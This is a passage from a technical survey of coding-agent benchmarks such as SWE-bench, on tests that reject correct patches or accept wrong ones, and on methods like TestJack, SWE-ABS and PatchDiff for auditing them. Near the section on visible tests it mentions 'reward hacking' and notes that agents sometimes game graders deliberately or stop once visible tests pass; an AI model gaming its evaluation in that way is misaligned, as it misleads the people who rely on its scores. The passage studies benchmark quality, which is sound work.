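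That fix fails because the original pull request also closed two other issues and made the function work when p isn't prime. Finding roots for p = 15 takes a different method, which solves the problem for 3 and 5 separately and then combines the answers. The task description covers only the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) examined all 500 Verified tasks and found 12 where the pull request resolves several issues but the description gives only one.

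The task django-16667 concerns a Django form widget that lets people pick a date from three menus. Slak reported in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError* that anyone could crash a page by putting an enormous year in the web address, because Python can't build a date from such a large number. Slak didn't say what the widget should return instead, but the hidden test requires the string `0-0-0`.

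The widget already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates, such as 31 February. An agent that reads this code and treats huge numbers the same way will return something like `1234567821345678-1-1` for Slak's example. Neither string is a real date, so the form can reject both, and the page no longer crashes. The agent fails the task because it followed the existing code, which is normally right when a description leaves something open.

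In django-13794, an agent can fail by fixing the reported bug in the obvious place. Django's `add` filter joins two values in a web page template. Paroz reported in *add filter is unable to concatenate strings with lazy string* that the result is empty when one value is a lazy string, which is text that Django works out only when needed. An agent could fix this inside the filter by first converting the lazy string to an ordinary one. The developers instead made lazy objects in general work with `+`, and one hidden test adds two lazy integers. The fix inside the filter passes the filter's tests but fails the lazy integer test, although Paroz never mentioned integers or any use of `+` outside the filter.

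The last example comes from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an audit of SWE-bench Pro. The agent must turn table-of-contents entries into text. The description specifies the exact spacing, and its examples have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. An agent that copies the examples exactly will fail, so here the test contradicts the description instead of adding to it. A longer description does not prevent this unless someone compares it with the tests. Running the description's examples on the reference solution would have revealed the extra space.

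### Would every reasonable solution pass?

Overly strict tests are harder to find than weak ones. A wrong patch that passes shows that a test is weak, but a patch that fails may be wrong, so someone has to compare it with an informal description of the task to decide whether the test should have accepted it.

Aggarwal and Hu look for strict tests without needing any failed patches. Their Spec-Test Coverage Gap is a score based on a thought experiment. Several competent developers work in the repository and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Each of them writes a correct fix. The question is whether all of those fixes would pass the fail-to-pass tests. The answer is a score from 1 to 4, and a task counts as strict if it scores 3 or 4:

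| Score | What the tests demand | Example from the judges' instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What the description states | Clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that the queue is empty |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | `round_half(2.5)` gives 2.0 instead of 3.0, and the test also expects −3.0 for −2.5 |
| 3 | One of several valid results | The issue asks for a clear error message, and the test requires exact wording |
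| 4 | Details of how the fix works | Saving a name that contains an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private helper and expects a question mark |

A test counts as strict only if it rejects a reasonable fix, so rejecting a patch that handles only the example in the issue doesn't make it strict. Rejecting one reasonable fix is enough for a score of 3 or 4, even if most developers would make the choice the test expects.

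The `round_half` example shows how difficult these judgements are. A developer could reasonably round halves by adding 0.5 and rounding down, which turns 2.5 into 3.0 and −2.5 into −2.0. This ordinary method would fail the test that the instructions present as fair.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score each task's strictness from its specification and tests, without access to the repository or the reference solution. The panel uses the lower score, so it flags a task only when both models rate it as strict.

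Aggarwal and Hu measured the panel's accuracy on tasks with known answers. The tasks with overly strict tests were 112 that OpenAI had left out of SWE-bench Verified because all three reviewers thought the tests might reject valid solutions, and 75 from SWE-bench Pro whose tests are treated as too narrow in SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a repaired version. The tasks with fine tests were 157 from SWE-bench Verified that all three reviewers had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 public submissions had solved, with different patches. Aggarwal and Hu developed the instructions on 40% of these tasks and used the rest for the final test.

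In that test, the panel flagged 89% of the strict tasks and 4% of the fine ones. It caught 97% of the strict tasks from the original SWE-bench but only 78% of those from Pro, where longer descriptions leave less unspecified. Claude alone matched the panel. GPT alone caught slightly more strict tasks but also flagged 18% of the fine ones, so the main benefit of using both was to reduce GPT's false flags.

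### How common strict tests are

The panel flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). Judging all the tasks, including the validation tasks, cost $94, so benchmark developers can afford to run this check before a release.

The earlier correction formula, c = (S − a) / (1 − r − a), also works for flags. If the panel wrongly flags 4% of fine tasks (a = 0.04) and misses 11% of strict ones (r = 0.11), the corrected share for Verified is still about 23%, because the two errors nearly cancel. If it wrongly flags 10% of fine tasks, the top of the study's 95% interval, the share falls to 17%.

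The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the validation tasks were all clear cases and a whole benchmark contains many that aren't. Agreement between the two judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), was 0.82 on the final validation tasks but only 0.61 on all of Verified. For Pro, nobody has a set of tasks known to be fine, so the false-flag rate is unknown.

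The judges can't see the repository, so they can't tell when existing code settles a detail that the description leaves open. Some of the flagged tests may be fair to an agent that explores the code. Language models can also flag a description for omitting details that it doesn't need. In *Good Benchmarks*, a guide based on building tasks for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) recalls a model that marked an instruction as insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall.

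A flag also doesn't show how often a test rejects correct work. The panel flagged four supposedly fine tasks, and their tests did require an arbitrary choice, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message. But nearly all the top submissions happened to make that choice, so tests like these do little harm to current scores.

Other studies report very different numbers. Of the 138 difficult Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, at least 59.4% had flawed tests or descriptions. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between issue and pull request in only 13.6% of Verified, and one task where the test requires exact text that the issue doesn't contain. That count of one looks too low, because `0-0-0` in django-16667 fits the same definition. A test can also be strict without requiring exact text, so the two studies' figures would differ even if both had no mistakes.

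Agents do much worse on the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's panel flagged. On average, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks in Verified and 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks also tend to be harder, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, as the results by estimated repair time show:

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks flagged | Average solved, flagged | Average solved, not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
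| Under 15 minutes | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over an hour | 58% | 16% | 68% |

### Loosening the tests and regrading old patches

These differences don't prove that the failed patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu used the regrading experiment mentioned earlier to check whether they were. From the top 30 submissions, they collected 2,186 patches that had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but no regression tests. The patches covered 108 of the 117 flagged tasks.

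Claude Opus 5.5 did the loosening. It received the specification, the tests, the reference solution and the judges' objections, but none of the patches. Its instructions were to change only what the specification left open, or to decline if the tests were fair. A loosened set of tests then had to meet three conditions:

1. At least one fail-to-pass test still fails on the unfixed code.
2. The reference solution passes everything.
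3. The submissions' patches that passed the original tests still pass.

The model produced acceptable new tests for 93 tasks and declined the other 15. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed. If all of these were correct, a submission using GPT-5.2 would gain the most, 60 tasks or 12 percentage points, and move from 23rd place to 14th.

Some of these patches were clearly correct. In django-11790, a login form's username field should include `maxlength="255"` in its HTML. The original test checks that the widget stores the number 255. One patch failed because it stored the string `'255'`, as Django's own character field does, even though it produced the same HTML. When the test checked the HTML instead, 22 of the 23 patches that Aggarwal and Hu regraded for this task passed.

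The issue in pylint-4661 is a request for Pylint to stop keeping data in its own folder in the user's home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share/`. The original test requires the cache directory instead, and none of the top 30 submissions passed it. All 30 passed the loosened test, including at least one that used the location named in the issue. But the loosened test accepts almost any absolute path that contains Pylint's name, even `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. A better repair would accept only the directory named in the issue and perhaps the cache directory the developers chose.

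### What the 29% control result means

Loosening any test can let more patches pass, even if the test was already fair. Aggarwal and Hu measured this on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. They told the model that the tests were fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway. Of 417 patches that had failed, 120 (29%) then passed.

A patch that passes a loosened test may well be wrong. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120 newly passing patches, and only 8% of patches passed on the other 74 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected two to four patches from each of those five tasks. In four of the tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test rightly covered.

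The share of failed patches on flagged tasks that were correct could be above or below 32%, the difference between 61% and 29%, because the two groups of tasks aren't similar enough to simply subtract one rate from the other. The model had to remove a requirement from every unflagged task but could decline on flagged ones, so the control may exaggerate how often wrong patches passed. But the model also changed a median of 11 lines on flagged tasks and only 5 on the others, which made wrong patches more likely to pass on flagged tasks.

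Counting tasks gives a clearer comparison because five unusual tasks can't dominate it. At least one patch changed from fail to pass on 80% of the flagged tasks and 24% of the unflagged ones. This is good evidence that many flagged tests reject correct work, though the number of wrongly failed patches remains uncertain.

In another version of the experiment, the model didn't see the judges' objections and could decline any task. It declined all 79 unflagged tasks and loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged ones, after which 49% of the patches on flagged tasks passed. One of the judges was the same model, so its decisions were not fully independent of the flags. The comparison also leaves out the 87 tasks that only one judge flagged, where the decisions would have been hardest.

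The main weakness is that none of the three conditions checks whether a loosened test still rejects a partial fix. Running the loosened tests on deliberately wrong patches would help, as would having engineers review a random sample of the 1,331 patches that now pass.

### When agents write the tests

A designer might ask an agent to write new tests from the specification instead of using the developers' tests. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 291 tasks from 13 Python repositories. In each task, an agent receives one requirement, the repository and a reference implementation, and is asked to write checks for that requirement and inputs to run them on.

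Zhong and colleagues then ran the checks on the correct reference, on an implementation that violates the requirement, and on at least one alternative that satisfies it. The checks count as faithful if they reject only the violation. None of the four agents managed this on more than 63% of the tasks:

| Model | Caught the violation | Rejected an implementation that meets the requirement | Faithful |
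| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

Zhong and colleagues attribute the wrong rejections to agents fitting their checks to the reference. The figures in the table aren't clean evidence of this, because each alternative the researchers made satisfies the requirement under test but breaks a neighbouring requirement of the same feature. A check that rejects an alternative might be enforcing that neighbouring requirement. Doing so would fall outside the agent's instructions, but it isn't the same as copying an incidental choice from the reference.

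In a more convincing experiment, the researchers gave the agents the faulty implementation as the reference on 100 of the tasks. They told the agents to treat the specification as the standard, but the agents' faithfulness still fell by 19 to 31 points. The share of these tasks on which Claude Opus 5's checks rejected the correct implementation rose from 4% to 31%. When its checks conflicted with the faulty reference, Claude usually treated the checks as wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol usually treated the reference as wrong, but it too rejected the correct implementation much more often than before.

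Hiding the reference solution doesn't solve the problem either. In *VerifierBench*, 19 models wrote graders without seeing one. The graders rejected 79% to 96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of correct ones. On the tasks taken from SWE-bench Verified, the average acceptance rate was 40%.

This happened partly because the agents tested their graders on solutions that shared their own assumptions. For the Verified task django-11734, an agent wrote a grader that wrongly ruled out changes to certain source files. Its trial solution changed only `query.py`, which the grader allowed, so the agent never noticed the mistake. To catch it, the agent needed to try a correct solution that changed one of the files the grader ruled out.

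### Writing tolerant tests

A sensible first step is to trace each test to the requirement it checks. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests agents on a networked game engine, did this for 1,032 of its 1,114 tests. In sympy-18199, this would have exposed the tests for the two issues missing from the task description. Removing those tests or adding the issues to the description would make the task fair.

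The remaining checks should look at results that matter to a user or caller. This often means comparing meaning instead of text, and going through a public interface instead of internal code:

| Task | Strict check | More tolerant check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| django-16667 | The widget returns `0-0-0` | The page loads and the form rejects the date |
| django-11790 | The widget stores the number 255 | The HTML contains `maxlength="255"` |
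| django-13794 | Two lazy integers work with `+` | The `add` filter joins a string and a lazy string |
| astropy-13033 | An error message has the exact expected wording | The right kind of error names the missing column |

Public interfaces also avoid most of the missing-name failures seen in pylint-4551.

A tolerant check can accept wrong solutions. In astropy-13033, the issue asks for an error that tells the user which required columns are missing from a table of measurements over time. The missing column in the hidden test is called `a`. A tolerant test that only looked for that letter would accept almost any English sentence, so the designer should give the column a distinctive name, such as `flux`.

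A test can also reject correct solutions by requiring a particular order when the description doesn't specify one. If `rename_tag("work", "job")` leaves a note with the tags `job` and `home`, for example, the test should accept them in either order. Comparing the lists as sets would allow this, but sets discard duplicates, so a function that left the note with `job` twice would pass. Duplicates are a likely bug when two tags merge. Sorting both lists before comparing them allows either order and still catches duplicates. When only part of the order matters, the test can check just that part, for example that each step comes after the steps it depends on.

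Sometimes a test can check an answer without storing the expected one. If `nthroot_mod` returns x, the test can check that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. This accepts any valid root. When a caller asks for all the roots and p is small, the test can also try every number from 0 to p − 1 to check that the function missed none of them.

Written guidelines of this kind help some graders more than others. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave nine short rules to an agent that writes graders. The rules included judging outcomes and checking an error's type instead of its message. Removing them cut agreement with the official grader from 0.79 to 0.25 (Cohen's kappa) on a customer-service benchmark, but by only 0.03 on SWE-bench Verified. Even with the rules, the graders accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

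The designer should therefore also run the tests on several correct solutions written by people or agents who haven't seen the reference. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used a similar check when repairing descriptions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, worked from the new description, and the repair went ahead only if that engineer's solution passed. Aggarwal and Hu's thought experiment is similar, but it imagines several developers.

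One passing solution is enough to show that the description can lead to a pass, but it can easily fail to reveal that the tests reject other correct solutions. If the tests reject a share r of correct solutions to a task, the chance that k independent correct solutions all pass is (1 − r)ᵏ. With r = 0.15, a single correct solution has an 85% chance of passing, so the problem would usually go unnoticed. The chance that every solution passes falls to 44% with five solutions, 20% with ten and 4% with twenty. Solutions from the same model are rarely independent, so it may take more of them to detect the problem.

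A test also needs checking when several agents fail it with the same answer. In a SWE-bench Pro task for the security scanner vuls, two of the four agent setups that Dan and colleagues ran reported an application's name as `Sample.app`. The instructions called for the folder name, but the test required `Sample` because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild old software, recommends investigating the benchmark whenever separate implementations agree with each other but not with the reference. The researchers found 28 defects in their own graders, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

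Agreement among models is only a reason to investigate, since several models can make the same mistake. Bercovich suggests temporarily telling the agent which method to use, adding hints, and running it again. If it now passes, the tests accept at least one sound solution, and the difficulty may have been in choosing the method. The designer still has to decide whether that choice is a fair part of the task or an arbitrary one. If the agent follows the method correctly and still fails, the problem is more likely to be in the tests.

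## Tests that accept wrong solutions

Each test runs a program on particular inputs, and most programs can receive far more inputs than anyone could test. A wrong solution passes if the tests happen to miss its mistakes. Here is a simplified `rename_tag` that works on the tags of a single note:

```python
def rename_tag(tags, old, new):
    return [tag.replace(old, new) for tag in tags]
```

A function that renames tags with Python's `replace` passes a test that renames `work` to `job` in a note tagged `work` and `urgent`. But it also turns the tag `homework` into `homejob`, because `replace` changes the text wherever it occurs. The function should have compared whole tags.

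Adding more tests of the same kind may not help. If a function is wrong for a share f of all inputs, and a designer tests n random inputs, the chance that every test passes is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 1%, that is 37% for 100 tests and about 5% for 300. But people test examples that come to mind rather than random inputs. A thousand tests with unrelated tags would all pass here, so somebody has to think of testing a tag that contains another tag.

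### Adding tests

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mistake in a SWE-bench task, seaborn-3010. The task is to make `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to x and y values, handle missing data. In the original test, both x and y have missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it raises an error when only x has missing values.

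UTBoost looks for such gaps by having GPT-4o write more tests. The model picks the files, functions and lines where a new test belongs, then writes 61 versions. UTBoost runs them on the reference solution and on the agents' patches that passed the original tests. If the results differ, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

The new tests exposed gaps in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. Across Verified and SWE-bench Lite, the study found 345 wrong patches. The new tests caught 262 of them, and the other 83 were found only because the researchers fixed the code that reads the test results. This code could mistake a comment for the name of a test when a log entry spanned two lines, and more than half of the tasks had errors in their lists of required tests. Designers should check that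 a benchmark counts its existing tests correctly before they write new ones.

The human review helps keep UTBoost from rejecting correct patches, but UTBoost still misses many wrong ones. On a later set of 11,041 passing patches for Verified, its tests rejected only 105. GPT-4o writes these tests from the issue, the code and the existing tests, without targeting a particular mistake.

### Looking for differences from the reference solution

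SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer's pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's existing tests on three agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. Counting these as failures would lower the agents' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points on average. Running all the existing tests may be the easiest improvement available to a benchmark designer, though the designer would need to leave out some tests, such as those that only check for spaces at the ends of lines.

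The researchers built PatchDiff to find mistakes that no developer had tested for. It identifies functions that the developers' tests call directly and that either the agent's patch or the reference solution affects. It then prompts GPT-4o mini to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other, and runs each test 20 times on both to filter out random results.

PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference solution. In sympy-22714, for example, a bug made sympy reject ordinary points on a plane whenever evaluation was switched off, with an error saying that imaginary coordinates aren't allowed. The reference solution corrects the check for imaginary coordinates, but one agent's patch skips it whenever evaluation is off. This removes the reported error but also makes sympy accept points that do have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's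 test creates such a point and checks that sympy raises an error.

### When a difference isn't an error

The researchers examined 77 of the patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue didn't make clear which behavior was correct.

In one undecided case, matplotlib-25311, saving a figure to a file crashed because the figure's canvas can't be saved. An agent's patch leaves the canvas out, so it is missing when the user loads the figure, while the reference solution keeps it available. Wang and colleagues describe the agent's approach as common practice, and the issue doesn't say whether the canvas should survive. A test that requires the canvas would expose the difference between the two solutions, but it might reject a correct patch.

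Between 29% and 95% of the differing patches could be wrong, depending on how many of the 51 undecided patches are. Adding every PatchDiff test to the benchmark would lower the three agents' resolve rates by 14 to 19 points, whereas the researchers estimate that the patches they confirmed as wrong inflated those rates by about 6 points.

In Yao and colleagues' notation for TestJack, a test written to detect a difference can check anything in B(G), including incidental choices outside B(P), so searching for weak tests produces overly strict ones. Two later systems try to avoid this. One checks new tests against alternative correct patches, and the other ties each test to a requirement in the task description.

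### Writing wrong patches on purpose

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, use wrong patches to find out what the tests miss. GPT-5 first writes a round of extra tests. It then makes altered versions of the reference solution, aiming for subtle faults that the original tests don't catch. Three models vote on whether each altered patch is relevant to the issue and whether it still behaves like the reference. The system acts on two kinds of surprise:

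- If a patch that behaves differently from the reference passes, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it.
- If a patch that behaves like the reference fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it.

This is a form of mutation testing, an old technique in which programmers insert faults into working code to see whether their tests notice.

The new SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 submissions to Verified, or 19.8%. They rejected at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading submission fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, and all 30 submissions changed rank. The number of rank changes overstates the effect, because small score changes can reorder submissions with similar scores. UTBoost's tests lowered the same submissions' scores by only 0.7 points on average, yet 24 of them changed rank. The correlation between the old and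 new rankings is a better measure. It was 0.98 with UTBoost and 0.82 with SWE-ABS, where 1 means that the order stayed the same.

After the loosening step, the researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests still enforced details of the reference solution. They corrected these tests before reporting the results above. If these 53 tasks are excluded, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15%, so about a tenth of the tasks account for almost a quarter of the rejections.

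Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In django-10973, the developers changed how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference solution converts the password to text first. SWE-ABS added a test with a password that isn't text, and 25 patches that skip the conversion failed. SWE-ABS counts those patches as wrong. A developer might reply that passwords are normally text and that the issue never mentioned any other kind.

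SWE-ABS also sorts 100 rejected patches by cause, attributing 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Every category it reports is a type of error, with none for patches whose correctness is unclear. That is hard to reconcile with PatchDiff's results, where two reviewers couldn't reach a verdict on two-thirds of the patches. The difference may be partly because the two systems wrote different tests and SWE-ABS had already removed some of the doubtful ones, but the 20% figure still looks more certain than it should.

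Tests that reject more correct solutions also lower scores, so a lower score doesn't show that the tests have improved. The agent from the earlier illustration was right 80% of the time and scored 0.70, with r = 0.15 and a = 0.10. If new tests cut a to 0.02 without changing r, its score falls to 0.684. If they also raise r to 0.20, it falls to 0.644. Only the first change is a clear improvement, and a designer has to look at the rejected patches to tell which one happened.

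### Finding a counterexample for each submission

TestJack starts from a submission that has passed the official tests. An agent running GPT-5.5 breaks the task description into requirements, notes which ones those tests cover, and looks for any that the submission might violate. For each suspected violation, it writes a test that must fail on the submission and pass on the reference solution. A second agent compares the test with the description alone and discards it if it requires more than the description does. Each remaining test is a counterexample that anyone can rerun.

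In one SWE-bench Pro task, the music server Navidrome must keep track of the image files for each album. The task description explicitly requires a new database column for them, but the official test only checks that scanning a folder finds `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol's solution passes this test but never creates the column, so the program has nowhere to store what it finds. Navidrome's existing tests fail on this solution with the message "no such column", but the benchmark doesn't run them.

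Yao and colleagues ran TestJack on 4,487 passing solutions from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. It found a counterexample for 1,545 of them, or 34.4%:

| Benchmark | Passing solutions | With a counterexample | Resolve rate before and after | Wrong solutions that had passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7%, 25.8% | 27% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4%, 36.4% | 24% |
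| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5%, 74.4% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7%, 52.9% | 25% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4%, 16.5% | 23% |

DeepSWE supplies most of the counterexamples. Without it, the overall figure is 18.6%.

The last column, calculated from the study's counts, estimates *a*, the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept. It treats every solution that failed the official tests as wrong. On Verified, 195 of 1,000 solutions failed and another 61 passed but had a counterexample, so the tests accepted 61 of 256 wrong solutions.

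The tests on all five benchmarks accept about a quarter of wrong solutions. Yao and colleagues point out that DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have the highest shares of passing solutions with a counterexample, even though their designers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the usual weaknesses. DeepSWE has more wrong solutions among its passes mainly because agents produce more wrong solutions there. Its tests may even be better than Verified's. Many of Verified's tests are too strict, so some of the 195 solutions that failed them were probably correct, which would mean that Verified's tests accepted more than 24% of the wrong solutions.

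All of this depends on TestJack's verdicts, which come from language models. The rule about comparing tests with the description should reduce unfair rejections, but it can't eliminate them when the description is ambiguous. In the DeepSWE task textual-richlog-follow-state, a text display has a setting for automatic scrolling and a new flag, `is_following_end`. The description doesn't define the flag when automatic scrolling is off. In that case, the reference solution sets it to false if the display is empty, but all 30 submissions set it to true and failed a new test as a result. TestJack attributed the failures to the description, under its rule for requirements that most models miss. One more sentence in the description would resolve the ambiguity.

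That test came from a cheaper version of TestJack, which audits up to three submissions per task and reuses each counterexample on the rest. It found 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had rejected, at 15.4% of the cost. It also rejected many that the full audit had cleared, and only about half of its 1,863 rejections matched the full audit's. Reusing a doubtful test repeats any mistake in it across the task's other submissions.

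Yao and colleagues also ran SWE-ABS on the submissions for DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. SWE-ABS's tests caught only 9.9% of the submissions that TestJack's full audit had rejected. This comparison favours TestJack, because its own verdicts are treated as correct. Still, some mistakes depend on how an agent built its solution, and a system that writes tests before seeing any submissions is unlikely to anticipate them.

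The drawback of TestJack's approach is that the benchmark keeps changing. Designers who add a counterexample to the official tests have to regrade earlier submissions to keep the scores comparable. Like the other three systems, TestJack checks only solutions that passed, so it can lower a score but can't restore points lost to a strict test.

### ProgramBench's checks on machine-written tests

ProgramBench has too many tests for anyone to read, and an agent wrote about four-fifths of them from scratch. Yang and colleagues therefore check the tests automatically, starting with 21 rules about assertions, the lines that make a test fail if a condition isn't met.

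One example test runs a program with `--help` and checks only that it exits without an error, so a program that does this but prints nothing would pass. Another accepts output that begins with either `gcc -c` or `clang -c`, although the original program prints one particular command. The agent has to revise any test that breaks a rule.

The rule against tests that accept either of two results suits ProgramBench, where the original program defines the right answer. Designers who borrow these rules should drop that one wherever the task description allows more than one result.

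The next check runs the tests on a dummy program that is obviously wrong, because a test that the dummy passes can't be checking much. When the agent wrote tests without the assertion rules or feedback from these runs, the dummy passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests. With both, it passed 3.7%, and Yang and colleagues deleted the tests it still passed. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 points lower on the revised tests, and their ranking didn't change. The agent had evidently been writing many tests that were too easy to pass, though the lower scores alone don't show that the new tests were fair.

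A test that rejects a dummy program, which hardly works, may still accept one that is only nearly right. For example, SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests reject the unfixed code, but many wrong patches pass them. The altered patches in SWE-ABS check tests more strictly because they resemble the mistakes a capable agent might make.

### What line coverage shows

Line coverage is most useful when it is low, because tests can't catch a mistake in a line they never run. In the Navidrome task, the official tests ran only 6.7% of the lines that GPT-5.6 Sol added, which was a good reason to look more closely.

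High coverage is weaker evidence, because a test can run a line without checking its result. For example, a test can run half of a program and assert only that the program didn't crash. Even a test with a sensible assertion may use an input that doesn't expose the bug. The wrong version of `rename_tag` has one line in its body, so the test with `work` and `urgent` covers all of it but still misses the bug.

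SWE-ABS's first round of new tests caught wrong patches on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that the first round had missed raised this to 198, and adding tests based on the altered patches raised it to 251. The average drop in resolve rate went from 10.3 points to 11.3 and then to 14.6. The first round may already have covered most of the important lines, so another project could gain more from the coverage step. But once the tests reach most of the code, writing tests for plausible mistakes seems to help more than covering the last few lines.

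Individual projects also differ widely from ProgramBench's average of 79.7%. Yang and colleagues separately compared the generated tests with the developers' own on 12 projects whose developers had tested the whole program's behaviour, which makes the comparison fairer. The generated tests covered an average of 62% of the lines in these projects, and the developers' tests covered 66%. For Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code, the figures were 13% and 25%. An agent could therefore pass all the generated tests for Doxygen and still get much of the program wrong.

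These figures describe the original program's lines, but the agent's version may divide the work differently. In the seaborn task, only the agent's patch contained the faulty check on the lengths of the two lists, so full coverage of the reference solution wouldn't have guaranteed a test for it. TestJack measures coverage of the submission and looks for branches that the official tests never run. This coverage is a better guide to where a particular solution might be wrong, but a designer can't measure it until the solution exists.

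### Should agents see some of the tests?

Developers often give an agent some tests, so a benchmark that does the same is closer to ordinary use. Visible tests also show names, formats and other details that the description leaves out, so the benchmark rejects fewer correct solutions. But the agent may stop as soon as those tests pass, even if its program is still wrong.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far code that does well on visible tests can still fall short of its specification. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, with one of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests of single features, and it can run those tests and revise its code many times. Held-out tests then combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables,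 grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test might need all three in one query. The specification says that people will use the features together, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

If s_visible and s_held-out are the shares of tests passed in each set, the gap is

Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests were often much lower. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points under each of three methods for deciding which version of the code to improve next. Weaker models had larger gaps, and giving agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably reduce them.

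The gap also tended to grow with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21), so length predicts the gap on any one task poorly. The largest gap on tasks under 10,000 lines was 21 points. On tasks over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, which means that at least one program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

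Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", a term for scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to reward. Agents sometimes game their graders deliberately, but ordinary mistakes also produce a gap, because combinations of features are harder to get right than single features. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, failures are independent, and each visible test covers one feature while each held-out test combines five. The agent would pass 95% of the visible tests and 77% of the held-out ones (0.95⁵), a gap of 18 points without any gaming. The gap is good evidence that visible tests overstate how well a program works, but it doesn't show whether gaming or ordinary mistakes are responsible.

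SpecBench can't show whether seeing the tests made the programs worse, either, because every agent saw them. Without the tests, an agent might have done no better on the combinations and failed more of the single features as well. *Building to the Test* (2026) addresses this question by varying the agent's access to 222 hidden tests across three levels. It has only 18 runs, so only a large difference between the levels would be convincing.

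A reasonable compromise is to show the agent some tests and hold others back for grading, as MirrorCode does. Which tests are held out matters as much as how many, because tests that closely resemble the visible ones will miss the same mistakes. A second test of `rename_tag` with `home` and `urgent` would add nothing, but one with `work` and `homework` would expose the bug. Held-out tests should therefore combine the stated features in new ways and use awkward inputs, as long as the specification still determines the right answer.

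## Showing that a task can be solved

When every agent scores zero on a task, the task may be hard or broken. A designer can find many broken tasks before any agent tries them. The easiest check is to submit the reference solution as if an agent had written it, and see whether it passes. It's also worth submitting an empty patch, which should fail.

### Replaying the reference solution

A reference solution that passed when the designer built the task may fail on someone else's computer. In the Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026), researchers replayed the reference solutions for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and only 454 passed at first. After they downloaded the official environments again, 481 passed. Some of the remaining failures occurred because their company's network sends web traffic through a proxy server, which several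 projects couldn't handle. On a clean network, 491 tasks passed all ten replays, two passed nine times and seven never passed, so an agent's failure on those seven isn't evidence about its ability.

The problem was much worse in FeatBench, one of the feature benchmarks, where the reference solutions passed on an average of 37% of the 156 tasks over five runs. About a third of the tasks come from one project, Conan, and these failed every time, apparently because of a build setting. Repairing the environment raised the average to 83% and GPT-5's score from 21.8% to 41.0%, so the original score had missed about half of what GPT-5 could do on this benchmark.

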